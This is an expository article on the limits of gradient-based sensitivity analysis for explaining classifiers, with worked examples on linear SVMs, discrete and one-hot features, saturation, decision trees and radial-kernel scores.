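# Limits of sensitivity analysis for discrete features and for linear support vector machines

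## What does sensitivity analysis measure?

Sensitivity analysis explains a machine-learning model by its derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. Researchers apply it mostly to classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes, to find which pixels of a photograph or which words of a text led to a decision. In engineering and statistics, the term also covers methods that vary the inputs over their whole range. The derivative exists for most modern models and takes little computation, but it is harder to interpret than it looks, because a feature can matter to a decision in more than one sense.

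### Scores, labels and derivatives

A classifier takes in a list of numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, …), each a feature of the thing to classify. It computes a single real number, the score f(x), from these features. It then compares the score with a threshold to get the label, the class it assigns to the input.

Take an invented classifier for pumps. It has two features, the vibration v in millimetres per second and the excess temperature t in tens of degrees above normal, and its score is

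f(v, t) = v² + 7t − 10.

A pump is labeled "faulty" if its score is above 0 and "sound" otherwise. A pump with v = 3 and t = 1 has a score of 9 + 7 − 10 = 6, so its label is "faulty".

The partial derivative of the score with respect to a feature, written ∂f/∂v for vibration, is the slope of the score along that feature while the others stay fixed. For this pump, it is 2v = 6 for vibration and 7 for temperature. Raising the vibration from 3 to 3.01 therefore raises the score by about 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 (the exact figure is 0.0601). The gradient, ∇f(x), is the list of all the partial derivatives at an input x. A partial derivative used to measure a feature's importance is called a sensitivity score. Some authors use the partial derivative itself, and others use its absolute value or its square.

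Many classifiers also output a class probability, an estimate from 0 to 1 of how likely the input is to belong to a class. A common way to get one from a score s is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which turns the pump's score of 6 into 0.998. By the chain rule, each derivative of the probability equals the corresponding derivative of the score times a factor that all the features share, so the pump's derivatives of 6 and 7 become roughly 0.015 and 0.017. This keeps the order of the features at one input but changes the sizes of the derivatives, and comparisons between inputs can come out differently.

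### The linear support vector machine

In a linear support vector machine (SVM), the score is a weighted sum, w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, and its sign gives the label. Training sets the weights w and the offset b. The partial derivative of the score with respect to a feature is that feature's weight.

The training problem goes back to *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995). Each training example xᵢ has a known class yᵢ, either +1 or −1. The points with a score of 0 form a flat boundary called a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions. If one hyperplane separates the two classes, usually many do, and the SVM uses the one with the widest margin, the empty strip between the classes. To fix the scale of w, the problem requires yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example, so positive examples score at least 1 and negative ones at most −1. The strip between those two scores is 2/√(w·w)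 wide, so it is widest when w is shortest. Columbia University's *SVM Tutorial* uses this to derive the usual form of the problem, which is to minimise w·w/2 subject to the constraints.

For a training set with a negative example at (0, 0) and positive examples at (2, 2) and (4, 3), the solution is w = (0.5, 0.5) with b = −1. The examples at (0, 0) and (2, 2) score −1 and 1, so they lie on the edges of the strip, whose width is the distance between them, 2.83. The example at (4, 3) scores 2.5, and deleting it would not change w or b. The examples on the edges are the support vectors, and Cortes and Vapnik proved that w is always a weighted sum of support vectors alone. Here, w is 0.25 times (2, 2) minus 0.25 times (0, 0).

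Real classes tend to overlap, and then no hyperplane satisfies every constraint. Cortes and Vapnik therefore let an example fall short of its constraint by some amount ξᵢ, but added a penalty for doing so. In the version now in common use, training minimises w·w/2 + C·Σξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0, where the constant C sets the size of the penalty. The term w·w/2 penalises the squared length of w, so training makes a weight larger only if that reduces C·Σξᵢ by more than it increases w·w/2.

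Cortes and Vapnik's full method first maps the inputs into a space of many more dimensions and draws the hyperplane there, which gives a curved boundary in the original feature space. The linear SVM omits this mapping. Both versions produce a score rather than a class probability, so applying the first definition of gradient explanations to SVMs took extra work.

### From a whole dataset to a single decision

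Researchers ranked inputs by their derivatives well before they tried to explain single decisions with them. Koyamada, Koyama and colleagues (2014), in *Principal Sensitivity Analysis*, trace the practice to Zurada and colleagues, who in the 1990s used it to find inputs that a neural network could do without, and to Kjems and colleagues, who drew the results as "sensitivity maps" of brain images. Such a map gives feature i the value

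sᵢ = ∫ (∂f(x)/∂xᵢ)² q(x) dx,

where q is the distribution of inputs. In practice this is the average squared derivative over a test set, and f can be the score of an SVM as well as the output of a neural network. Squaring stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling in the average. It also throws the sign away. When Koyamada and colleagues mapped a network that recognised numerals, the squared map did not distinguish strokes whose presence marks a numeral from strokes whose absence marks it.

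An average over a dataset can also be wrong about the case in hand. This was the complaint of Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, and their remedy was to take the gradient at the one input whose label needs explaining. For two classes, let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to the positive class at x. The explanation of the decision at x₀ is the vector

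η(x₀) = ∇p(x) at x = x₀.

The gradient has one entry per feature. A positive entry means that a small increase in the feature raises the probability of the positive class, and a negative entry means that the increase lowers it. The size of the entry measures how strong the influence is. For more than two classes, Baehrens and colleagues differentiate the probability that the input does *not* belong to its assigned class, so a positive entry marks a feature whose increase would weaken the decision.

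Their examples show that a feature's local influence can differ between data points. In one, a classifier separated the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species, and the vectors showed that *Iris setosa* differs from *versicolor* by its smaller petals and *Iris virginica* by its larger ones. In another, a model predicted whether chemical compounds cause mutations. The derivative for an epoxide group was positive in almost all the compounds that contained it, except steroids, where it was nearly always just below zero. Toxicologists already knew that steroids are immune to the epoxide's effect, but an average over all compounds would have hidden this exception.

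SVMs do not supply p(x), and in some nonlinear SVMs the score is a poor substitute because it approaches zero far from the training data, where its slope can point to the wrong class. Baehrens and colleagues instead estimated p(x) from the labels that the SVM gave to the training points. They placed a Gaussian on each point and took the probability of a class at x to be that class's share of the Gaussians' total height there. They chose the width of the Gaussians so that the estimate agreed with the SVM's labels as often as possible, and then differentiated the estimate. On handwritten twos and eights, the estimate and the SVM disagreed on only 2% of the test images. However, matching labels does not guarantee matching slopes, and this method gives exactly the same explanation for any two classifiers that label every point alike, however much their scores differ.

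The digits also allowed a rough check of what the vectors are good for. Baehrens and colleagues altered each image step by step in the direction of its vector, towards the other class. Some twos turned into recognisable eights. Several others did not get there, and neither did many of the eights on their way to two. The vector came from the original image and stayed the same throughout, so the check shows how far a slope at the starting point can guide a large change: sometimes all the way, sometimes not. (At some inputs the gradient is zero and gives no direction at all, a limitation the same paper discusses.)

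A few years later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the idea to image recognition in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They computed the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel of one photograph and displayed the absolute values as a "saliency map". For colour images, they kept the largest absolute value across each pixel's three channels. They justified the method with a linear approximation, in which the network's score near the given image is approximately w·x + b, where w is the gradient. They used the score of the class rather than its probability because they had found, in a companion technique, that the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the others fall.

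*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) gives the squared derivative (∂f/∂xᵢ)², now taken at a single input, as a common formulation of sensitivity analysis. It ranks single features exactly as the absolute value does, but the squares also add up to the squared length of the gradient, so each feature gets a definite share of a total. For the faulty pump, that total is 36 + 49 = 85, while the score is 6. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), who used the squared form on a text classifier in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, say that the total has no direct relation to the amount of evidence for the class.

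### Three questions about one pump

Someone who asks why the classifier labelled the pump faulty could be after any of three numbers.

A feature's sensitivity score measures how fast the model's score changes for a tiny change in that feature. For this pump, temperature has the highest sensitivity score at 7, and the next highest is 6.

The measured effect is how much the score changes for a given real change, so it depends on which change is made. For example, a mechanic could tighten the mountings, which lowers the vibration from 3 to 1, or fit a fan, which lowers the excess temperature from 1 to 0.5. Tightening the mountings lowers the score by 8, to −2, and the pump's label becomes "sound". Fitting the fan lowers the score by 3.5, to 2.5, and the label stays "faulty".

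A feature's contribution is how much of the present score it accounts for. The vibration contributes 9 and the temperature 7, and the constant is −10. A contribution is measured from a baseline, a reference value that stands for the feature's absence. Here the baseline is 0 for both features. If a healthy pump vibrates at 1, then 1 may be the better baseline for vibration, and with that baseline its contribution drops to 8.

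| | Sensitivity score | Measured effect of the repair | Contribution (baseline 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 6 | −8 | 9 |
| Temperature | 7 | −3.5 | 7 |

A mechanic who went by the sensitivity scores would fit the fan, and the classifier would still label the pump faulty. Multiplying the slope by the size of the repair helps only partly. For the mountings, this gives a predicted fall of 6 × 2 = 12, but the real fall is 8 because the slope flattens as the vibration drops. The sensitivity score also depends on the unit of measurement. If the temperature is recorded in single degrees, its derivative shrinks from 7 to 0.7 even though the pump and the classifier haven't changed, while the measured effect and the contribution stay at −3.5 and 7.

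The literature distinguishes these in much the same way, but with two terms instead of three. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call a method local if it describes the response to infinitesimal changes around the input, and global if it describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) makes a similar distinction and adds that local values must be multiplied by the input to estimate a change in the output. This estimate can still be wrong, since it gives the correct contribution for the pump's temperature (7 × 1 = 7) but twice the true contribution for the vibration (6 × 3 = 18).

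Montavon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity analysis addresses the question "what makes this image more/less a car?", but the reader usually wants to know what makes it a car. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels could uncover more of the bird and raise the score, so a sensitivity map would mark the flowers, even though the red comb and wattle, not the flowers, support the label.

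In practice, people easily substitute one of these questions for another. Simonyan and colleagues motivate their maps with a linear model, in which they write that the magnitude of a weight defines the importance of its pixel. This ignores the pixel's actual value, on which its contribution depends. In *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, Hechtlinger (2016) averaged the derivatives of a film-review classifier over its test set, got 0.096 for the word "excellent" and −0.160 for "worst", and described such an average as approximately the effect of the word on the prediction. That effect is the difference between the predictions for a review with the word and without it, so it is a measured effect rather than a slope. Both substitutions can be harmless, and the following sections test when they are by comparing the sensitivity score with measured effects and contributions.

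## What does a derivative mean for a feature that has no values in between?

The pump's vibration can rise from 3 to 3.01, so its derivative describes a change that could happen. A film review, however, either contains the word "excellent" or doesn't. A classifier usually records this as a feature x equal to 1 or 0, and no review has x = 0.01. Hechtlinger acknowledged that the film-review classifier is not differentiable in such features, and took the derivatives as though each feature could vary over an interval slightly wider than 0 to 1. This works in practice because a neural network's formula accepts any real number, but the derivative then depends on the formula's values at inputs like 0.01, which the classifier never receives.

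### Functions that agree at 0 and 1

Suppose x is 1 when a review contains a word and 0 when it does not, and the review's score is 1 or 0 to match. The functions f(x) = x and f(x) = x² both give the correct score for every possible review, but their derivatives are 1 and 2x. For a review without the word, the sensitivity score is therefore 1 under the first function and 0 under the second, although adding the word raises f(x) by 1 in both cases. For a review with the word, the sensitivity scores are 1 and 2.

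Many more functions give the same scores at 0 and 1. The term c·x(1 − x) is zero at both values, so adding it to a score changes no possible output. Its derivative is c(1 − 2x), which shifts the slope by c at x = 0 and by −c at x = 1.

| Score | Value at 0 | Value at 1 | Slope at 0 | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x², or x − x(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x + 10x(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 11 | −9 |

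In the last row, the slope at 1 has the wrong sign. The two slopes in each row average to the measured effect of 1, but only because the added term is so simple. Adding d·x(1 − x)(1 − 2x) also leaves both outputs unchanged, and it raises both slopes by d. With a suitable c and d, the two slopes can be any pair of numbers. If a classifier has many such features, adding a separate term for each one can produce any gradient at a given input.

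*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves a related theorem for data on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the feature space. The outputs on the data determine the slopes along the surface, but the slopes at right angles to it can be chosen freely. Purely discrete inputs are isolated points with no direction along the data, so the outputs determine no slopes.

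A trained network contains one definite formula, and its derivative describes that formula. But someone who asks why a review got its label wants to know how the classifier behaves on reviews. Two networks that give every possible review the same score behave identically on reviews, but their sensitivity scores can be completely different.

### When the derivative is exact

There is an important exception. Suppose that the score is linear in the feature xᵢ as long as the other features stay fixed. It then has the form a + b·xᵢ, where a and b may depend on the other features, and

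∂f/∂xᵢ = b,

f(xᵢ = 1) − f(xᵢ = 0) = (a + b) − a = b.

So the sensitivity score equals the measured effect of switching the feature on, whether the feature is currently present or absent.

For any set of outputs on 0/1 features, exactly one function passes through all of them and is linear in each feature separately. It is called the multilinear extension. With two features, it is

f(x₁, x₂) = f(0,0)(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + f(1,0)x₁(1 − x₂) + f(0,1)(1 − x₁)x₂ + f(1,1)x₁x₂.

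The values in between can be read as probabilities. If each feature is independently present with probability xᵢ, then f(x₁, x₂) is the expected score. However, the formula has a term for every combination of features, so 20 words require more than a million terms. *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (2019) uses the same construction for categories and estimates the expected output by averaging over random draws.

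A multilinear score can still contain interactions. Let g and n record whether a review contains "good" and "not", and let the score be 2g − 3gn. The derivative for "good" is 2 − 3n, so it is 2 in a review without "not" and −1 in a review with it. Both match the measured effect, but the match holds only when one word is added or deleted at a time. In a review with both words, the derivatives correctly imply that deleting "good" raises the score by 1 and that deleting "not" raises it by 3. Deleting both raises it by only 1, although the separate effects add up to 4.

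Some standard statistical models have this form. *Oops I Took A Gradient* (Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues, 2021) lists the formulas of several, including the Ising model, whose score is a weighted sum of single features and products of two features. The score is multilinear if no feature is multiplied by itself. But for a 0/1 feature, w·xᵢ² and w·xᵢ are equal, so a modeller can write the term either way, and the choice changes the derivative.

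A neural network's score is usually not multilinear, because its layers make the score curve as a feature goes from 0 to 1. Converting a score to a probability also introduces a curve. For example, if the score is −1 + 2x, its derivative is 2, which is exactly how much the score changes when x goes from 0 to 1. The logistic function converts the two possible scores to probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, which differ by 0.46, but the derivative of the probability is 0.39 at both x = 0 and x = 1.

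### Categories

Many features are categories with more than two values. Programmers usually code them as one-hot vectors, with a 1 for the category that applies and a 0 for each of the others. In DNA, for example, the letter A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and C becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). At a position that holds an A, the partial derivative for C describes a move from (1, 0, 0, 0) towards (1, 1, 0, 0), which would be a letter that is both A and C. Unlike the endpoint for a present-or-absent feature, (1, 1, 0, 0) is not a possible input.

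The entries of every valid one-hot vector sum to 1, so adding c(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1) to the score doesn't change its value for any valid input, but it raises all four derivatives by c. Suppose the letter present is A and the derivatives for A, C, G and T are 3, 1, 2 and 2. With c = −3, they become 0, −2, −1 and −1, and A's sensitivity score falls from the largest of the four to zero. *Concave Statistical Utility Maximization Bandits via Influence-Function Gradients* (2026) defines the gradient only up to a constant added to every entry.

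Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, looked for the effect in networks trained to classify artificial DNA sequences with known patterns planted in them. They measured the angle between the gradient at each position and the plane on which the four entries sum to 1. At about 20–40% of positions the angle was above 30°, so the part of the gradient pointing off the plane was more than half as long as the whole gradient. The angle also tended to be larger when training started from larger random weights, so this part of the gradient partly reflects the starting weights.

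To fix this, they subtract the mean of the four derivatives from each one. Both sets of derivatives above then become 1, −1, 0 and 0. In their tests, this brought the sensitivity maps closer to the planted patterns.

The remedy works because it keeps the differences between entries, and only those could carry meaning. A real substitution of C for A lowers x_A from 1 to 0 and raises x_C from 0 to 1, so the estimate of its effect is

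∂f/∂x_C − ∂f/∂x_A.

A shift of all four derivatives by c cancels out, so the estimate is −2 in both versions of the example. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this difference to find single-character changes that would make a text classifier err. It is faster to compute than the exact method, which, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains, runs the model once for every possible swap. *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments* (Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi, 2024) showed that, for the letter that is present, subtracting the mean gives the same result as averaging the estimated differences between that letter and all four letters.

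Even the differences depend on what the model does between valid inputs. Adding a term c·x_A·x_C does not change the score of any valid input, because a position never holds both A and C. But at a position that holds an A, the term raises the derivative for C by c and leaves the other three unchanged. The estimated effect of changing A to C therefore shifts by c while the estimates for G and T stay the same, so a suitable c can change the ranking of the three substitutions. This is the earlier problem again, because the added term equals c·t(1 − t) on the straight line from A to C, where t is the fraction of the distance covered.

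The same exception applies here if the score is linear in the four entries while the other positions stay fixed. The difference between the derivatives for two entries is then exactly the measured effect of the substitution.

### Counts and words

A count, such as the number of times a word occurs in a text, has more than two possible values, so it may not have an exact derivative, because a straight line can always join two outputs but usually not three. For example, the Poisson distribution is a common model for counts. Grathwohl and colleagues give its log-probability, up to a constant, as x·log λ − log Γ(x + 1), where λ is the average count and Γ(x + 1) is a smooth function that equals the factorial x! at whole numbers. Suppose λ = 3 and the count is 2. Raising the count to 3 leaves the log-probability unchanged, while lowering it to 1 reduces the log-probability by 0.41. The derivative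 at 2 is 0.18, which is wrong for both steps, and no single slope could be right for both.

A model's outputs at whole-number counts don't determine its derivative there. The function c·sin(2πx)/(2π) is zero at every whole number and has a slope of c there, so adding it to the model shifts the derivative with respect to a count x by c without changing the output for any possible count.

Text classifiers often represent each token (a word or part of a word) by an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. These numbers are continuous, so a network can compute its derivative with respect to them. But a dictionary of 5,000 words supplies only 5,000 points in the embedding space, and the network never receives a point between them. In a second film-review network, Hechtlinger used a dictionary of this size with 50 numbers per word and ranked the words in a review by the length of their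 gradients. That length is the slope in the steepest direction, and there may be no other word in that direction.

Suppose that embeddings have two numbers and that the gradient at some word is (6, 0.5). The gradient's length is about 6, but if a possible replacement differs from the word by (0, 2), the estimated effect of the swap is only 6 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. In general, the estimate is the dot product of the gradient and the difference between the two embeddings. By the chain rule, this equals the difference between the derivatives with respect to the two words' one-hot entries. Another common practice is to multiply the gradient by the word's own embedding instead. This estimates the effect of moving to the word from the zero vector, which need not represent any word.

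In practice, too, gradients can be changed almost without changing outputs. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) built text classifiers whose predictions matched the originals' 98–99% of the time, but their gradients highlighted irrelevant words.

### Are trained models smooth enough?

Wang and colleagues altered their models on purpose. Defenders of derivatives on discrete inputs usually argue that ordinary trained models are often smooth enough between valid inputs for the slope to serve as an estimate. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) support gradients but don't go this far. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, they recommend gradients for continuous features and attribute the noisy results on text and images to the discreteness of word occurrences and whole-number pixel values.

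Grathwohl and colleagues justify using derivatives for discrete features by pointing out that many discrete models are written as smooth functions of real numbers and merely evaluated at separate points. For a 0/1 feature, they estimate the effect of a flip as the derivative if the feature is 0, and as minus the derivative if it is 1. *Enhanced gradient-based MCMC in discrete spaces* (2022) describes this as treating a discrete function as continuous and approximating it by a first-order Taylor expansion, which assumes the slope at the current point stays constant. One gradient gives estimates for all the features at once.

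Their guarantee assumes that the gradient changes slowly, since the estimate is good only if the slope stays roughly the same all the way to the new value. Because several smooth functions can fit the same discrete model, they advise choosing the one whose gradient changes most slowly. Between x and x², this rule picks x, whose derivative equals the measured effect.

However, Grathwohl and colleagues use the estimates to draw random samples from a model, where errors matter less than they do in explaining a decision. Their method uses the estimates only to propose flips, then computes the true scores before accepting or rejecting each one. A poor estimate therefore slows the sampling but doesn't bias the samples in the long run. A sensitivity map includes no check against the true scores. Someone explaining an existing classifier also can't choose the smoothest formula, because the classifier's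 formula is already fixed.

Discrete training data doesn't enforce smoothness either, since no training example lies between the valid inputs. Any smoothness has to come from the design of the network and the training procedure. Sometimes a network does seem to be smooth. When Hechtlinger used the averaged derivatives of the 0/1 film-review network as the weights of a linear classifier, the two gave the same label to 24,907 of 25,000 test reviews. This suggests that the network was nearly linear but doesn't prove it, because labels depend only on the sign of the score. For example, a score and its cube always have the same sign but can have very different slopes.

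Sasse and colleagues compared the scores themselves, using a network that predicts from a stretch of 251 DNA letters how accessible that stretch is in 81 types of cell. They estimated the effect of every single-letter substitution from the gradient, then measured it by making the substitution. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.7 on average, and between 0.61 and 0.82 when they varied the network's design and training. That is useful for a quick scan, but a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation unexplained and doesn't show whether the estimates have the right size. During training, the correlation peaked at 0.85 and fell to 0.71 by the time the network predicted best. Sasse and colleagues suspect that the network learned roughly linear effects first and nonlinear ones later.

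*Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* (Valencia and Hendrix, 2023) reports an even clearer difference between two networks trained to tell RNA that codes for proteins from RNA that does not. One network learned only to classify, and the other also learned to translate RNA into protein. The second classified better, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.96 against 0.91. But its gradients were much worse at predicting the effects of substitutions, and even its best gradient-based estimate did substantially worse than the first network's worst.

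## Why does the derivative miss a feature when only a large change alters the output?

With discrete features, the derivative can depend on values that the classifier never receives. Even if we accept the formula's output at those values, the derivative can miss features that decide the outcome, because all derivatives are close to zero where the output is nearly flat around an input.

### Two worked examples

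Write σ(s) for the logistic function of a score s. Suppose that a spam filter has a single feature x, which is 1 if an email contains a certain link and 0 if it doesn't, and that its output is the probability

p(x) = σ(20(x − 0.5)).

Without the link, the output is σ(−10) = 0.00005. With the link, it is σ(10) = 0.99995, so the measured effect is about 0.9999. The slope of σ(s) is σ(s)(1 − σ(s)), and s rises by 20 for each unit of x, so the derivative with respect to x is 20σ(s)(1 − σ(s)), or about 0.0009 at both x = 0 and x = 1. The curve is steep only around x = 0.5, where its slope is 5, and no email has x = 0.5. The sensitivity score therefore underestimates the measured effect by a factor of about 1,100.

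Now suppose that the feature is a count from 0 to 10, such as the number of failed logins on an account, and that the probability of an attack is σ(5(x − 7.5)). At x = 2, the derivative is about 6·10⁻¹². The measured effect depends on how far the count moves:

| Change in the count | Change in the output |
|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0.0000000002 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.0006 |
| 2 to 7 | 0.08 |
| 2 to 8 | 0.92 |
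| 2 to 10 | 0.999996 |

One fix is to replace the derivative with a one-step difference, the change in the classifier's output when the feature moves to its next possible value. This fully solves the problem for the link, which can only be present or absent, but does almost nothing for the count. A step from 2 to 3 changes the output by less than a billionth, and a single step shows most of the effect only if the count is already 7 or 8. To find the effect from 2, someone has to try larger changes and decide which of them is relevant.

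In both examples, only the conversion to a probability makes the output flat. The scores, 20(x − 0.5) and 5(x − 7.5), are straight lines, so their derivatives exactly predict the effect of a change of any size. But neural networks also contain curved functions in their inner layers. If σ(5(x − 7.5)) is the output of a unit in the middle of a network, the score itself can be flat at x = 2.

### Saturation inside a network

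The most common curved function in neural networks is the rectifier, max(0, s), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use it to build a very small example:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

Suppose a function f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 its derivative is 0, although f(2) − f(0) = 1. Multiplying the derivative by the input still gives 0. The flattening can also be gradual. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example 1 − e^(−5x), which increases by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1 but has a derivative of only 0.034 at x = 1.

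Saturation can also change the ranking of features. If we add a second feature z with a weight of 0.01, the output becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − x) + 0.01z. At x = 2 and z = 1, with a baseline of 0 for both, x contributes 1 and z contributes 0.01. The derivatives are 0 for x and 0.01 for z, so a sensitivity map would highlight only z.

Something like this seems to happen in real networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) examined Inception, a 22-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The network recognised a reflex camera in one photograph with a probability of 0.994, but most of the pixels with large derivatives lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out parts of that background, to test whether the network relied on it, raised the probability slightly, to 0.997.

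Thirty random photographs were then dimmed by multiplying all their pixel values by a factor between 0 and 1. The output flattened for every photograph as the factor rose towards 1, and for most it flattened at about 0.2. The scores before conversion to probabilities flattened too, so using them instead would not have solved the problem here.

This experiment doesn't quite prove that the individual derivatives were small. Dimming changes all the pixels together, so the slope along that path is a weighted sum of the derivatives, in which large positive and negative terms could cancel. For the camera, though, the average absolute size of the derivatives was also nearly zero at full brightness and much larger in the dimmed versions.

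Sundararajan and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that the derivatives for important features are large early in training and shrink only once the network has learned those features well. This would explain how a well-trained network can saturate even though training relies on derivatives and stalls where they vanish. If they are right, the derivative is least informative for the network's most confident decisions.

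Language models saturate in a similar way. In attention, each position in a text collects information from other positions as a weighted average. The softmax function computes the weights from attention scores and makes them sum to 1. When a weight is close to 0 or 1, a small change in its score barely affects the weight. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used gradients to estimate the effect of replacing one internal value of a model with its value on a different text. The estimates missed many components with large measured effects, especially those that feed into the attention scores. Recomputing the softmax exactly, and using the gradient only for the rest of the model, removed many of these misses, which is good evidence that the flat softmax caused them.

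### Thresholds, decision trees and labels

Some functions stay flat until the input reaches a threshold. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example max(0, x − 10), whose derivative is 0 below x = 10 and 1 above it. If x goes from just below 10 to just above, the output barely changes, but the product of the derivative and the input jumps from 0 to a little over 10. A threshold can therefore make the sensitivity score far too small below it and the estimated contribution far too large above it.

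Decision trees are the extreme case. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests, such as whether the count is above 7, and gives the same output to all inputs with the same test results. Its derivative is therefore zero except at the thresholds, where it doesn't exist. A random forest averages many trees, so its output has more and smaller jumps but is still flat between them. Adding up the derivatives along a path from one input to another doesn't help, because they are zero almost everywhere on the path, as *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019) points out.

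*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that the gradient of a tree at one input gives no information about its predictions elsewhere. For any tree and any finite set of other inputs, if a threshold passes through the input under study, one can shift it slightly without crossing any of the other inputs. The resulting tree has a zero gradient at that input and makes the same predictions on all the others. A zero gradient therefore rules out no possible set of predictions on those inputs.

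Finite steps do better if they are large enough. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) recommends them for trees because a long step often crosses a threshold. It adds that the spread of the results over a dataset can indicate what fraction of the steps crossed one. *Jacobian Aligned Random Forests* (2025) sets each feature's step length according to how widely that feature varies in the data. This is sensible, but a typical step can still be too short for a particular input, as the step from 2 to 3 failed logins is.

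*Regression Trees Know Calculus* (2024) uses the structure of a tree to estimate the gradient of the smooth function that the tree was trained to approximate. This is useful to someone studying the data, but it doesn't describe how the tree itself responds to a small change.

Any classifier becomes a step function if its output is the label instead of the score. The pump with a vibration of 3 and an excess temperature of 1 has a score of 6, so its label is 1 ("faulty") rather than 0 ("sound"). The score's derivatives with respect to the two features are 6 and 7, but the label's are both 0, because no tiny change in either feature takes the score below 0. Tightening the mountings still changes the label from 1 to 0.

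The gradients that Baehrens and colleagues got by smoothing an SVM's labels depend heavily on the width of the Gaussians. In one illustration, the width that reproduced the SVM's labels most accurately gave useful gradients near the boundary between the classes but zero gradients inside each class. A larger width gave gradients inside the classes that pointed towards the other class. With a still larger width, some gradients pointed the wrong way. They recommend the middle width as more useful in practice, although it follows the SVM less closely. The SVM's labels don't determine the right amount of smoothing, so the explanation depends partly on the choice made by the person who set the width.

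### The centre of a cluster and the region far from the data

Baehrens and colleagues also discuss a case with three clusters of points in a row from left to right, where the middle cluster belongs to one class and the outer two to another. Only the horizontal coordinate x₁ distinguishes the classes. At the centre of the middle cluster, the probability of its class is at its maximum, so the gradient is the zero vector.

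One remedy is to use second derivatives, which measure how fast the slope itself changes. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives. Suppose the probability of *not* belonging to the middle class is 1 − e^(−x₁²), and the class is centred at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. Both first derivatives are 0 there. The second derivative is 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the Hessian correctly shows that x₁ is the feature that matters. It can't show whether to move left or right, because both directions lead to the other class.

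Baehrens and colleagues concede that this remedy fails if the probability is flat in a whole region. The second derivative is then also close to zero. In the failed-login example, the first derivative predicts that a move from 2 to 10 raises the output by 5·10⁻¹¹. Adding the second-derivative term increases the prediction to 10⁻⁹, but the true change is almost 1. For the link in the email, the same correction raises the estimate from 0.0009 to 0.01, which is a hundredth of the measured effect. For the rectifier example at x = 2, the second derivative is exactly 0.

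Second derivatives can improve the estimate when the curve is less extreme. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) used them to correct gradient estimates of the effect of replacing one component's output inside a language model. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on a task of completing a sentence with the right name, the correction reduced the average error for the five most influential components from 20% to 8% of the range of true effects. But on the same task in a smaller model, Pythia-410M, the error rose from 22% to 47%, because the replacement was too large a change for one correction. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%, because this method uses derivatives at points away from the original input.

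Zhang and Wang also divide the second-derivative term by the first-derivative estimate, and suggest distrusting the estimate when the ratio is above about 0.3. The ratio is 10 for the link and 20 for the failed logins, so the second derivative can help detect a bad estimate even when it can't correct it. This relies on the logistic function never being completely flat. For the rectifier at x = 2, both terms are 0, so the ratio is undefined. Zhang and Wang's procedure flags every component whose first-derivative estimate is exactly zero, including components that have no effect on the model's output.

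A different failure is the one that led Baehrens and colleagues to avoid SVM scores, whose slope can point to the wrong class far from the training data. An SVM with a radial kernel computes its score by adding up bell-shaped curves centred on its support vectors, plus an offset. Suppose there is one positive support vector at 2 and one negative one at −2, and the score is

f(x) = e^(−(x−2)²) − e^(−(x+2)²).

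The boundary between the classes is at x = 0. At x = 4, the score is 0.018 and the derivative is −0.073, so a small increase in x lowers the score. As x keeps increasing, the score approaches 0 but never crosses it, and the label stays positive. The label becomes negative only if x decreases past 0. The derivative correctly describes how the score changes near x = 4, but using it to choose a direction for making the label negative would move x away from the boundary.

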